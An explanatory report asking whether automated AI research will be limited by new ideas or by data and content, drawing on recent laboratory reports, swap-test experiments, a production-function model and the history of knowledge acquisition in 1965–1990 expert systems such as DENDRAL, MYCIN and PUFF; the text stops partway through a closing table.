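# Is Automated AI Progress Limited by New Ideas or by Data and Content?

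## What the question asks and how AI systems are built

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose, run and judge AI experiments with little human help. Large companies now pursue it openly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

Suppose a laboratory gets there and gains thousands of AI researchers that never tire. AI might then improve much faster than it does now, because a shortage of good methods was what had held it back. Or the new researchers might invent methods by the hundred and then wait: for data nobody has collected, for practice tasks nobody has built, for tests that take as long as they take. Other obstacles are possible too. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that even with millions of virtual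 researchers, progress may run up against the difficulty of dividing their work, coordinating it and putting the pieces back together. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

In this report, a *new idea*, or new method, is a change in how people build or train a system. *Content* is the facts, rules, text, examples, practice tasks and experimental results that a system learns from or reasons with. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with a model, and researchers often count it in FLOPs, meaning arithmetic operations. The claim at issue is that once AI does the research, ideas become easy to produce and content becomes the *bottleneck*, roughly the input whose increase would help most.

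That claim is older than ChatGPT. It originated with people who built expert systems, a quite different kind of AI. The comparison makes sense only with a rough idea of how each kind works.

### Expert systems

An expert system solves specialist problems with two separate parts. The *knowledge base* stores facts and rules about the specialty. The *inference engine* is a general procedure for drawing conclusions from them.

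A program for diagnosing cars that will not start might have a rule that if the headlights are dim and the starter motor only clicks, the battery is probably flat. A common kind of inference engine works backwards from such conclusions. It picks one, such as a flat battery, finds every rule that leads to it, and checks each rule's conditions. If no stored fact settles whether the headlights are dim, the engine looks for another rule that would, and if there is none, it displays a question for the user. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the engine records the conclusion, which may satisfy a condition in another rule.

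This procedure doesn't depend on cars, so the same engine can give medical advice if someone replaces the car rules with rules about blood infections. A programmer can therefore write the engine once and reuse it, but every new specialty needs its own rules, and somebody has to get them from an expert and put them into a form the program can use. This job is called *knowledge acquisition*.

### Language models

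A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values, and nobody writes rules into the model.

The first and broadest stage is *pretraining*. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next "token", which may be only part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. If *p* is the probability the model gave to that word, training reduces the average of −log *p* over the whole collection of text. Confident wrong guesses raise this average much more than confident right ones. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument, so the model learns these during training. The text replaces the rules that people had to write by hand for an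 expert system.

Training after pretraining includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a well-known test called SWE-bench. In it, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix is checked against the project's own tests. A test like this can be turned into a training *environment*, which consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader. The grader here is a set of software tests, but in other environments it can be a proof checker, a person or another model.

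Reinforcement learning does not need a worked answer to copy, so the model can find a solution that nobody has written down, provided the grader can recognise it. But if every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt succeeds, the scores do not show which attempts to favour. Useful tasks therefore have to be near the limit of what the model can already do.

Laboratories can also train models on *synthetic data*, which is data that a model has written or transformed. For example, a laboratory might have a model rewrite messy web pages as clean explanations, or produce thousands of worked solutions and keep the ones that pass a check. In a related method called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT and used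 3% as much training compute. Ho adds that such figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Imitating an existing model also does not, by itself, give a laboratory a better model than the best one it already has.

With both kinds of system in view, the three terms look like this:

| | In an expert system | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| New idea | A way to attach degrees of confidence to rules | The Transformer, the network design behind current leading models |
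| Content | One more rule about ignition faults | A cleaner collection of web text, or a new coding task with its tests |
| Compute | Machine time for working through the rules | Chips running for weeks or months during training |

The table's rows overlap more than they appear to, especially on the language-model side. Researchers usually measure progress by how much less compute a better recipe needs to reach the same performance. If the old recipe took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and the new one takes 10²⁴, the *compute multiplier* is four. The multiplier times the compute actually used gives the "effective compute", the amount that the old recipe would have needed. Ho's examples of improvements that produce such a multiplier include both rotary embeddings, a method for representing the positions of words in a text, and the filtering of training data. The first is a new idea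 and the second mostly improves content, but both are measured by the same multiplier. People often call the total "algorithmic progress", which Ho considers a bit of a misnomer for this reason.

Methods and content also overlap in a second way, which matters more for the future. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning both turn methods and compute into content. A model writes text or attempts tasks, and a grader separates the good results from the bad. Where this works well, a laboratory short of content can use compute to make more. Where it works badly, because no reliable grader exists or because the answer depends on a measurement nobody has taken, extra compute will not make up the shortage. Much of the disagreement about automated research is about how much of the needed content can be made this way.

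### Three separate questions

People tend to ask whether ideas or data "limit AI progress" as though that were one question. It is at least three:

- What drove past progress?
- What limits progress now?
- What would limit progress once AI systems do the research?

The main obstacle in a project can change once AI speeds up part of the work. Suppose a typical improvement to a model takes a team 100 days: 10 to come up with the idea, 60 to write code and analyse results, and 30 to wait for experiments to run. Coding and analysis take up most of the time, so anyone studying the project's history would name them as the main obstacle. If AI systems then make the thinking, coding and analysis 20 times faster, those 70 days shrink to 3.5, but the experiments still take 30, so the project takes 33.5 days. The project is only about three times faster, and waiting for experiments now takes up about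 90% of the time. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that it has already seen this effect, with human review of code becoming a new bottleneck as Claude produced more of it.

Published views on language models vary in the same way. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about tenfold a year, though the rate could plausibly be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, but their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better data and that some methods also help more as training runs grow, but is not sure that these explanations account for all of it. Ho expects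 compute to be the obstacle to future progress. If the best methods show their value only in very large training runs, a laboratory full of AI researchers would still need the chips for those runs.

So one can consistently hold that data best explains past progress, that human review is an obstacle now, and that compute is the likely limit later. But the answers affect one another. Ho points out that the case for a compute limit weakens if data drove past progress, since AI researchers might then speed things up a great deal just by building better environments. People who expect content to be the bottleneck can draw a less hopeful conclusion from the same history. If most past progress came from data, a laboratory that cannot get more of the right kind has lost its main source of improvement.

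Some also argue that new ideas are the scarce input. An Anthropic essay describes a possible future in which progress stalls because more compute and data do not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a successor to the Transformer. Anthropic thinks this stall is unlikely. It argues that ideas of that size arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. In its scenario of full automation, the pace depends on compute and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient ways to use it. None of the essay's scenarios includes a shortage of data or practice tasks as an obstacle. Anthropic may expect compute to supply any missing content, but the essay does not argue this.

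### How far laboratories had automated AI research by late 2026

According to the laboratories, AI systems had taken over much of the work of carrying out research but little of choosing what to work on. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

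OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation uses agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks on their own, running code and using tools. By mid-August it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

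OpenAI published a second report in November, with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents were by then completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. The word "intern" still fits these results, since interns work under supervision.

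Measures of activity do not show how much faster the models themselves improve. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The outside evaluator METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores that had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

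An index of scores cannot show whether AI systems achieved this by finding new methods, by building better data and environments, or by getting more out of a growing stock of chips. Anthropic may well have evidence that could distinguish between these. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

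## What it means for content to be the bottleneck

An experiment we call the *swap test* can separate the effect of new methods from that of better data, at least in simple cases. It involves training two models with the same compute as last year's model. The first uses this year's training method on last year's dataset, so any improvement over last year's model comes from the new idea. The second uses last year's method on this year's dataset, so any improvement comes from the new content.

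### The swap test

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on all 49 combinations. Data contributed more than methods did. The two contributions were fairly easy to separate, since adding one effect for the recipe to another for the text accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

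Credit for progress can't always be divided cleanly between method and data. Suppose a new method alone gives a compute multiplier of 2 and a new dataset alone gives 3. If the two are independent, together they give 6. But if together they give 12, the extra factor of 2 appears only when both are present, and the method's share of the credit depends on where the comparison starts. Adding the method to the old system gives a gain of 2, while removing it from the new system gives a loss of 4. Gains can also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a series of improvements in method one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all of the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than the baseline.

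Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. If a laboratory keeps the same modern Transformer design and buys more chips every year, its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a plain Transformer.

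A fair swap also needs a score that doesn't favour either dataset. Prediction error is unsuitable because some texts are easier to predict than others. Patel and Han therefore used ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on these than an older set of pages linked from Reddit. A test of legal knowledge might well have reversed the ranking.

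### Four hard cases

Laboratories train small models to pick out the useful pages from the web. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this that amounts to half of the swap test, since everyone uses the same training recipe and only the dataset changes. The best filter was a simple classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half were examples of instructions with good answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. With this filter, the final model's score rose from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping only the top 10% of pages worked best.

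By the swap test, this gain counts as content because the recipe for the final model didn't change. But the gain came from a method for choosing among existing pages, and such methods can be reused. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes a newer classifier that also worked on two further collections of web text. Running the swap test one stage earlier, on the filtering step, separates the method from the content. A gain from changing the filter on the same raw pages belongs to the filter, while a gain from putting more raw pages through the same filter belongs to the pages.

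Even at that stage, whether extra content helps, and by how much, can depend on the method already in use. Li and colleagues found that adding text from Wikipedia, books and similar sources raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 for a crudely filtered collection, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for pages that had passed the best filter.

A program that learns from its own games has no dataset to hold fixed. DeepMind (2017) first trained earlier versions of its Go program, AlphaGo, on thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion. A researcher could save Zero's games and train the older program on them, but those games exist only because of the new method. Training Zero on the old human games would remove its main innovation. The swap test therefore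 gives no clear answer, and it is more accurate to say that an idea turned compute into content. This worked because the rules of Go provide a reliable way to grade each game.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is plainly content under the swap test. The decision to build it was an idea in the everyday sense, arguably a very good one, but it was not a new way to build or train a model, and people still had to label the photographs. The version that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) calls ImageNet has 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, and a larger version has 14 million. An AI system could propose a hundred datasets in an afternoon, but if they needed new photographs or human labels, collecting those would take as long as before.

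The last case is the Vision Transformer, a method from Dosovitskiy and colleagues that works well only with a great deal of data. It cuts a picture into patches and treats them like words in a sentence. Older image networks have useful assumptions built in, such as the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, but a Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples. With 9 million training images, one version did much worse than an older network that used a similar amount of computation, and with 90 million or more it did better. A swap test would therefore show that the new idea was harmful on the small dataset and valuable on the large one.

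Two months later, the result for small datasets changed too. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) reached 83.1% accuracy with a Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached about 78% with a model of that size trained from scratch. Touvron and colleagues reached 85.2% when their model also learned from a teacher model. The largest Vision Transformer, trained on 303 million images, had reached 88.55%. So hundreds of millions of images had seemed necessary partly because nobody had yet found a better training method.

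### Past contributions and present needs

Even when the swap test gives a clear answer, it measures an input's average contribution over some period. Whether that input is the bottleneck today depends on its marginal value, which is how much a little more of it would help now with everything else fixed.

How much something has already contributed can differ greatly from how much improving it further would help. Li and colleagues compared tools for extracting readable text from web page code. Two careful tools gave scores of 24.1 and 24.5, against 20.7 for the ready-made text files that most open datasets relied on. Better extraction had contributed a good deal, but a team already using one of the careful tools would gain almost nothing by switching to the other.

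Patel and Han see similar limits in their own result. Most of their text collections are selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment shows the benefit of choosing better from a finite stock, but not the benefit of adding new high-quality data. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with the good.

They think a compute multiplier understates the value of methods, too. Much research on model design has made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Small models hardly need such improvements, so experiments on small models show little of their value.

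### A slower pace or a ceiling

People who say that content will limit automated research may mean that progress will stop at some level, or only that it will be slower. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that it will only be slower. Today, laboratories improve their data largely by extracting what human experts know, or what people have already built into software. AI systems that surpass those experts will have to construct better data from scratch, which is harder. But Davidson expects this to make every later step harder by roughly the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, if successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

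This depends on the handicap staying in proportion. Suppose instead that each improvement also requires four months of collecting measurements. The same steps then take 16, 10 and 7 months, and later ones approach four months each, so progress continues but stops accelerating. Progress would hit a true ceiling only if improvement beyond some point depended on content that nobody can obtain at any speed.

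Few people in the debate seem to argue for a true ceiling on AI progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news report on both camps, concludes that they disagree much more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One side expects the transformation to begin within months of AI automating its own research, and the other thinks the necessary advances could take five years, twenty, or longer.

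### How far ideas can replace content

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs when one can partly stand in for the other. It is called the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (0.5 I^r + 0.5 D^r)^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Here *I* is research effort on ideas, *D* is content and *Y* is the pace of progress, and all three equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The weights of 0.5 are only for illustration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted functions of this kind to data from four AI companies, with compute in place of content, but its estimates of *s* depended heavily on how the model was set up.

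Now let AI systems multiply research effort by 100 while content stays at 1.

- If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.505, or about 2.
- If s = 1, then r = 0. The formula would divide by zero, but as *s* approaches 1 its value approaches the square root of I × D, which is 10.
- If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and Y = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 5.5², or about 30.

At s = 0.5, no amount of research effort can push the pace of progress, *Y*, above 2 unless content grows. This is Amdahl's law again, with content as the half of the work that has not sped up. Models could still keep improving under this cap, at up to twice today's rate. If research effort rises a hundredfold and content rises tenfold, then *Y* = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.055, or about 18.

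| Ease of replacement | Pace with 100 times the research effort | Pace if content also rises tenfold | Effect on pace of 1% more content, after research effort has risen 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 2 | 18 | +0.99% |
| s = 1 | 10 | 32 | +0.5% |
| s = 2 | 30 | 43 | +0.09% |

The last column measures how tight the content bottleneck is. Before research effort rises, 1% more content adds about 0.5% to the pace in all three cases. Measuring the importance of content at that point therefore can't show whether a hundredfold increase in research effort would double the pace or multiply it by 30. For the same reason, a history of what drove progress is weak evidence about *s* unless it covers periods when the balance between research effort and content changed a lot.

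*s* is unlikely to be a single number, because content has several aspects. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, the range of knowledge and skills it contains. Ideas seem able to replace much of the quantity. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with a fixed supply of text and no limit on compute. Part of the new recipe was to train several models independently and average their predictions. The paper estimates that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the full new recipe's best result. Training the extra models took more compute, so compute as well as ideas replaced some of the text.

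Coverage is harder to replace. A company may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and no record of how anyone built them. A better learning method might infer some of the missing steps, but it cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, similarly argues in Transformer's report that much of what AI research requires is either in the heads of individual people or depends on studies that nobody has run.

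Davidson replies, in effect, that *s* will rise. People learn new jobs from far less data than AI systems now need, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible, and automated researchers would look for a way to achieve it. Davidson also expects their method to work outside the field they develop it in, as the Transformer did when it spread from text to images and sound. AI systems would still need some real-world data, but little enough to collect in a few months. This seems a reasonable argument about jobs that people already do and can demonstrate. It is weaker where nobody has the knowledge yet, because a person would also have to wait for an experiment to produce it.

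The formula treats research effort and content as separate inputs, but AI researchers can also use their effort to make content. Suppose that every hundredfold increase in research effort brings a tenfold increase in useful content. Then even at s = 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in effort raises the pace to 18 instead of 2. The cap also disappears, and another hundredfold increase raises the pace to about 198. Whether content is the bottleneck therefore depends on how far ideas can replace content and how far they can produce it.

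Davidson expects AI systems to write better demonstrations than any they were trained on by thinking longer about each one, and to build practice tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Sceptics in Transformer's report argue that, outside mathematics and code, a model cannot generate realistic data about a messy real-world setting until it understands that setting, and that it needs data from the setting to understand it.

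Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the parallel objection that a shortage of compute for experiments would cap the acceleration. That objection also requires a low *s*, but AI researchers can make at least some content themselves, while they can't make more chips just by writing.

Data and compute limits are sometimes hard to tell apart. Methods like the Vision Transformer help only in large training runs, which use both more data and more chips. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale could well block an intelligence explosion, but counts it as a compute limit because it would arise even if data were plentiful.

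### Whether better synthetic data is itself an idea

One objection to counting synthetic data as content is that a model learns from better synthetic data because somebody found a better way to generate it. An algorithm generated AlphaGo Zero's games, so on this view the whole improvement was algorithmic. Credit is also hard to divide in reinforcement learning on tasks that people wrote. The tasks were of little use for training until researchers had a method that could learn from them, and the method is of little use without tasks. The question of which caused more of the progress may have no answer.

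The distinction between ideas and data is also unclear in work on human data. *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, an essay from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, rejects an either-or choice between models and data. Its main example is Snorkel, a system that creates a training set by combining labels from several unreliable sources. Snorkel uses a good deal of statistical theory to estimate how often each source is wrong, and which sources tend to make the same mistakes, without any correct labels to compare them with.

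Whether content looks like the bottleneck can depend on how content is defined. In the earlier case, research effort rises 100-fold, AI systems use some of it to produce ten times as much useful content, and the pace rises 18-fold. If content means whatever a model learns from, it has grown tenfold and *s* is 0.5. Content then looks like the bottleneck, since the pace would only have doubled without the increase in content. If content means only what comes from outside the laboratory, such as human writing and new measurements, it hasn't grown at all. The same 18-fold rise then implies an *s* of about 1.3, and ideas seem to replace content fairly easily.

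The laboratory is the same under both descriptions. The broader definition is more useful for studying automated research because it distinguishes replacing content from producing it, and the two can fail for different reasons. Replacing content can fail because a learning method is too inefficient, while producing it can fail because a grader is too unreliable to tell good synthetic data from bad. Forecasters can avoid choosing a definition by estimating how much faster AI researchers could make progress if nobody outside the laboratory supplied new text, tasks or measurements. In this example, the answer is 18 times under either definition.

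## Knowledge acquisition in the expert systems of 1965 to 1990

By 1977, Edward Feigenbaum's research group at Stanford University had spent twelve years building some of the first expert systems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) concluded from this work that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it contains, and only "very secondarily" from the generality and power of its inference method. Programs therefore had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". This idea later became known as the knowledge principle.

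Much of the earlier research in AI was a search for general methods that would work on any problem. One reason the Stanford group doubted this approach was that even the best human problem-solvers do poorly outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. Other researchers were slow to accept this view. According to Feigenbaum, in 1967 people typically responded to the group's first program by saying that it sounded like good chemistry and asking what it had to do with AI.

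### DENDRAL

That program was DENDRAL, which the group began in 1965. It worked out how the atoms in an organic molecule are connected, mainly from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and measures the pieces. It did this in three stages:

1. It looked for patterns in the readings that suggested particular groups of atoms.
2. It generated every arrangement of the atoms that fitted those clues and any constraints from the user.
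3. It predicted the readings that each arrangement would produce, compared them with the real ones, and ranked the candidates.

The first and third stages used rules from chemists, such as rules about which bonds tend to break in which surroundings. The second stage was a general algorithm.

The best evidence for the knowledge principle is how uneven DENDRAL's performance was. It matched human experts at interpreting instrument readings only for the few molecular families for which chemists had supplied detailed rules. Within those families, it was usually more accurate than the experts and much faster. The program was the same for every family, so the difference in performance must have come from the rules.

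Feigenbaum also describes an analysis in which the rules about mass spectrometry left more than 1.25 million possible structures. When the team added readings from a second kind of instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the correct structure remained. The team saw effects like this dozens of times.

But DENDRAL's method mattered too. When chemists had no instrument readings and wanted a list of structures that met certain constraints, no human could rival the program. This was because of its second-stage algorithm, which mathematicians could prove would list every structure exactly once. The group also had to write a new version of that algorithm before DENDRAL could handle molecules containing rings, and adding more rules about fragments would not have solved that problem. So the knowledge principle seems to hold only once a program has a method that is good enough for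 its task.

### MYCIN and one of its rules

The group's next major system, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. One of its rules, Rule 85, has four conditions:

- the culture came from the patient's blood
- the organism is Gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a certain laboratory stain
- the organism is rod-shaped
- the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection

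If all four hold, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

To identify an organism, MYCIN looks up all the rules that draw conclusions about identity, including Rule 85. The culture source that the physician has already entered satisfies the rule's first condition. MYCIN then asks about the stain and the shape. For the last condition, it first looks for other rules that could settle it, such as one that infers weakened defences from a recent course of treatment. If every condition holds, MYCIN records 0.6 in favour of *Pseudomonas*. It then tries the other rules about identity, because several organisms may be plausible.

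When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as *a* + *b* − *ab*. Rules with strengths 0.6 and 0.4, for example, give a combined strength of 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76. A physician can ask why MYCIN needs a piece of information, and the program displays the rule it is working on.

These rules were enough for MYCIN to perform at the level of specialists. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) describes a blind test on ten meningitis cases. Eight outside experts judged the treatments proposed by MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a student, as well as the treatment each patient actually received. MYCIN scored 52 out of a possible 80, the best physician 50, the actual treatments 46 and the student 24. The difference between MYCIN and Stanford's infectious disease specialists was not statistically significant, though ten cases is a small sample.

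MYCIN did this with about 450 rules and no model of how the body works or how a disease develops. Its inference method, working backwards from possible conclusions, was simple and already well known. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective chapter by members of the MYCIN project, says they were somewhat surprised that this was enough.

### Using the same engine for other subjects

With PUFF, a program for interpreting lung function tests, the Stanford group tried to reuse MYCIN's engine in another specialty. The engineers replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs. These rules came from a specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, and no medical textbook of the time contained them.

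The engineers and the specialist worked out the rules from 100 cases, then tested PUFF on 150 others. PUFF agreed with the expert interpretations in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and on whether a near miss in severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of conversation with the specialist. The test measured agreement with expert opinion, so it can't show how often the experts were right.

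PUFF is a version of the swap test in which the method stays fixed and the content changes. Alone, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an inference engine can't diagnose anything without rules, so any working program built on one will appear to owe everything to its rules. Keeping the rules and changing the method is more informative. The MYCIN team did some of this when it varied the strengths attached to its rules. The precise values hardly mattered, and four or five levels would have worked as well as a continuous scale. The team also believed that reasoning in a different order, such as forwards from the data, would have reached the same conclusions. A better engine would probably have added little for this kind of task.

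Other projects used EMYCIN ("essential MYCIN"), the engine packaged with tools for entering new rules. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes two of them. SACON advised engineers on how to use a complicated program for simulating stresses in structures such as aircraft wings. CLOT diagnosed bleeding disorders. Moving from medicine to engineering required very few changes to the engine, mostly in the wording of its questions and advice.

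However, these successes came from problems that suited the engine, and the lack of a suitable method could still stop a project no matter how much the experts knew. MYCIN-like programs chose from a fixed list of possible conclusions based on a single set of observations. EMYCIN did not fit problems that required close control over a sequence of steps, and the Stanford researchers gave up on using it for such problems.

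### Why experts could not simply state what they knew

Most of an expert's useful knowledge is heuristics, rules of thumb that come from experience and often have no rigorous justification. Feigenbaum thought experts unintentionally kept much of this knowledge private, since an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This would explain why professions train newcomers through apprenticeships rather than textbooks alone.

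The usual way around the problem was to discuss specific cases. A knowledge engineer, who knew the program and learned enough of the specialty to ask sensible questions, wrote down the expert's first attempt at a set of rules. The engineer then ran the program on a case and showed the expert the result. Wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the program's rules sometimes surprised and frustrated PUFF's specialist. Each such mistake pointed to a condition the specialist used in practice but had not thought to mention.

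*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter from the MYCIN project, describes this cycle. The expert proposes a change, and the engineer makes it and reruns old cases to check that nothing has broken. If something has, the engineer returns to the expert. Otherwise, the expert tries new cases until something goes wrong, and the cycle begins again. The team considered the slowness of this cycle one of the main problems in building an expert system.

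Before any of this, the expert and the engineer had to agree on what the program would reason about and in what order, which was often the hardest part. Bennett and Engelmore found that without such a plan, experts typically produced "a confused and unusable web of facts". For SACON, the engineer pretended to be EMYCIN and asked the expert what the program would need to know to give its advice, then what it would need to know to find that out, and so on.

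The MYCIN team had hoped that experts could add rules one at a time without looking at the rest, but this was only partly true. To decide whether a new piece of evidence deserved a strength of 0.4 or 0.8, some experts needed to see the existing rules for the same conclusion. They sometimes also needed to understand how the engine would use the new rule. In MYCIN's early years, much of the work took place outside the cycle, because experts kept suggesting kinds of knowledge that the program couldn't use until engineers rewrote part of it. That work is hard to classify as either ideas or content, since the engineers were changing the method in order to add the content.

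### Early attempts to automate the work

The group tried to remove the knowledge engineer from the cycle with TEIRESIAS, a program by Randall Davis that helped experts correct MYCIN directly. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led them back through the reasoning to the step that had gone wrong. The expert could then change or add a rule, and TEIRESIAS reran the case. It also summarised what existing rules of each type had in common, so it could point out when a new rule seemed to lack a usual condition.

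MYCIN's medical specialists never used the full TEIRESIAS program routinely, though its developers considered the experiment a success and reused much of it in EMYCIN. Buchanan notes the more basic limit that TEIRESIAS could help correct and fill out a knowledge base already largely in place, but could not help an expert organise a new subject from scratch.

A more ambitious approach skipped the interviews and learned rules from data. The Stanford group built META-DENDRAL because it had come to see knowledge acquisition as the bottleneck in building useful programs. META-DENDRAL received molecules with known structures and their mass spectrometer readings, and looked for rules about how the molecules break. First it worked out which broken bonds could explain each reading. It then started with the most general rule possible, roughly that anything can break anywhere, and made it more specific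 step by step, keeping only versions that the evidence supported. Finally it merged rules that rested on the same evidence and adjusted others to exclude counterexamples.

In some tests, META-DENDRAL rediscovered rules that the group had earlier obtained from chemists. It also found rules for a family of complex ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a leading chemistry journal published them in 1976. The program had added to what the experts knew, but it depended on DENDRAL's existing way of describing molecules and on spectra that chemists had measured.

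A study of soybean diseases that Michalski and Chilausky published in 1980 compared learned rules with an expert's rules directly. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, report its main results. The researchers first settled on 41 features that a farmer could observe without special equipment, such as the time of year, the rainfall and the appearance of the leaves. They then produced two sets of rules:

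- For the expert-derived set, they wrote down how plant pathologists said they made each diagnosis, giving more weight to the main symptoms than to those that merely confirmed it.
- For the learned set, they gave a program several hundred cases with the pathologists' diagnoses, and it worked out the rules itself.

The learned rules' first choice was correct in 97.6% of 340 test cases, against 71.8% for the expert-derived rules. When the alternatives each system suggested also counted, the figures were 100% and 96.9%, so the pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease but were worse at ranking it first. The pathologists could apparently recognise a disease more reliably than they could explain how they recognised it.

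The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had reanalysed a public copy of the data. One expert-derived rule associated a root disease with unusually low rainfall, but rainfall was unusually high in all ten relevant cases. A second rule contradicted its learned counterpart about rainfall, and Edwards could not tell which was right. Edwards also could not reproduce the published results, but this is weak evidence against them because the public data differed from the original. Mistakes like the one about the root disease would have made the pathologists' knowledge look worse than it was. They are also a weakness of the interview method, and a program that learned from those ten cases would have been very unlikely to make the same mistake.

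Learning still required experts. They helped decide which features mattered and supplied the diagnosis for every training example, but the program saved them the job of turning their judgment into rules.

### How much the shortage of knowledge explains

By 1981, then, people who built expert systems had good reasons to call knowledge acquisition their bottleneck. But the smaller systems did not take long to build:

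| System | Task | Rules | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Interpreting lung tests | 55 | Under 50 hours with the expert, plus the engineers' own work |
| CLOT | Diagnosing bleeding disorders | About 60 | About 60 person-hours |
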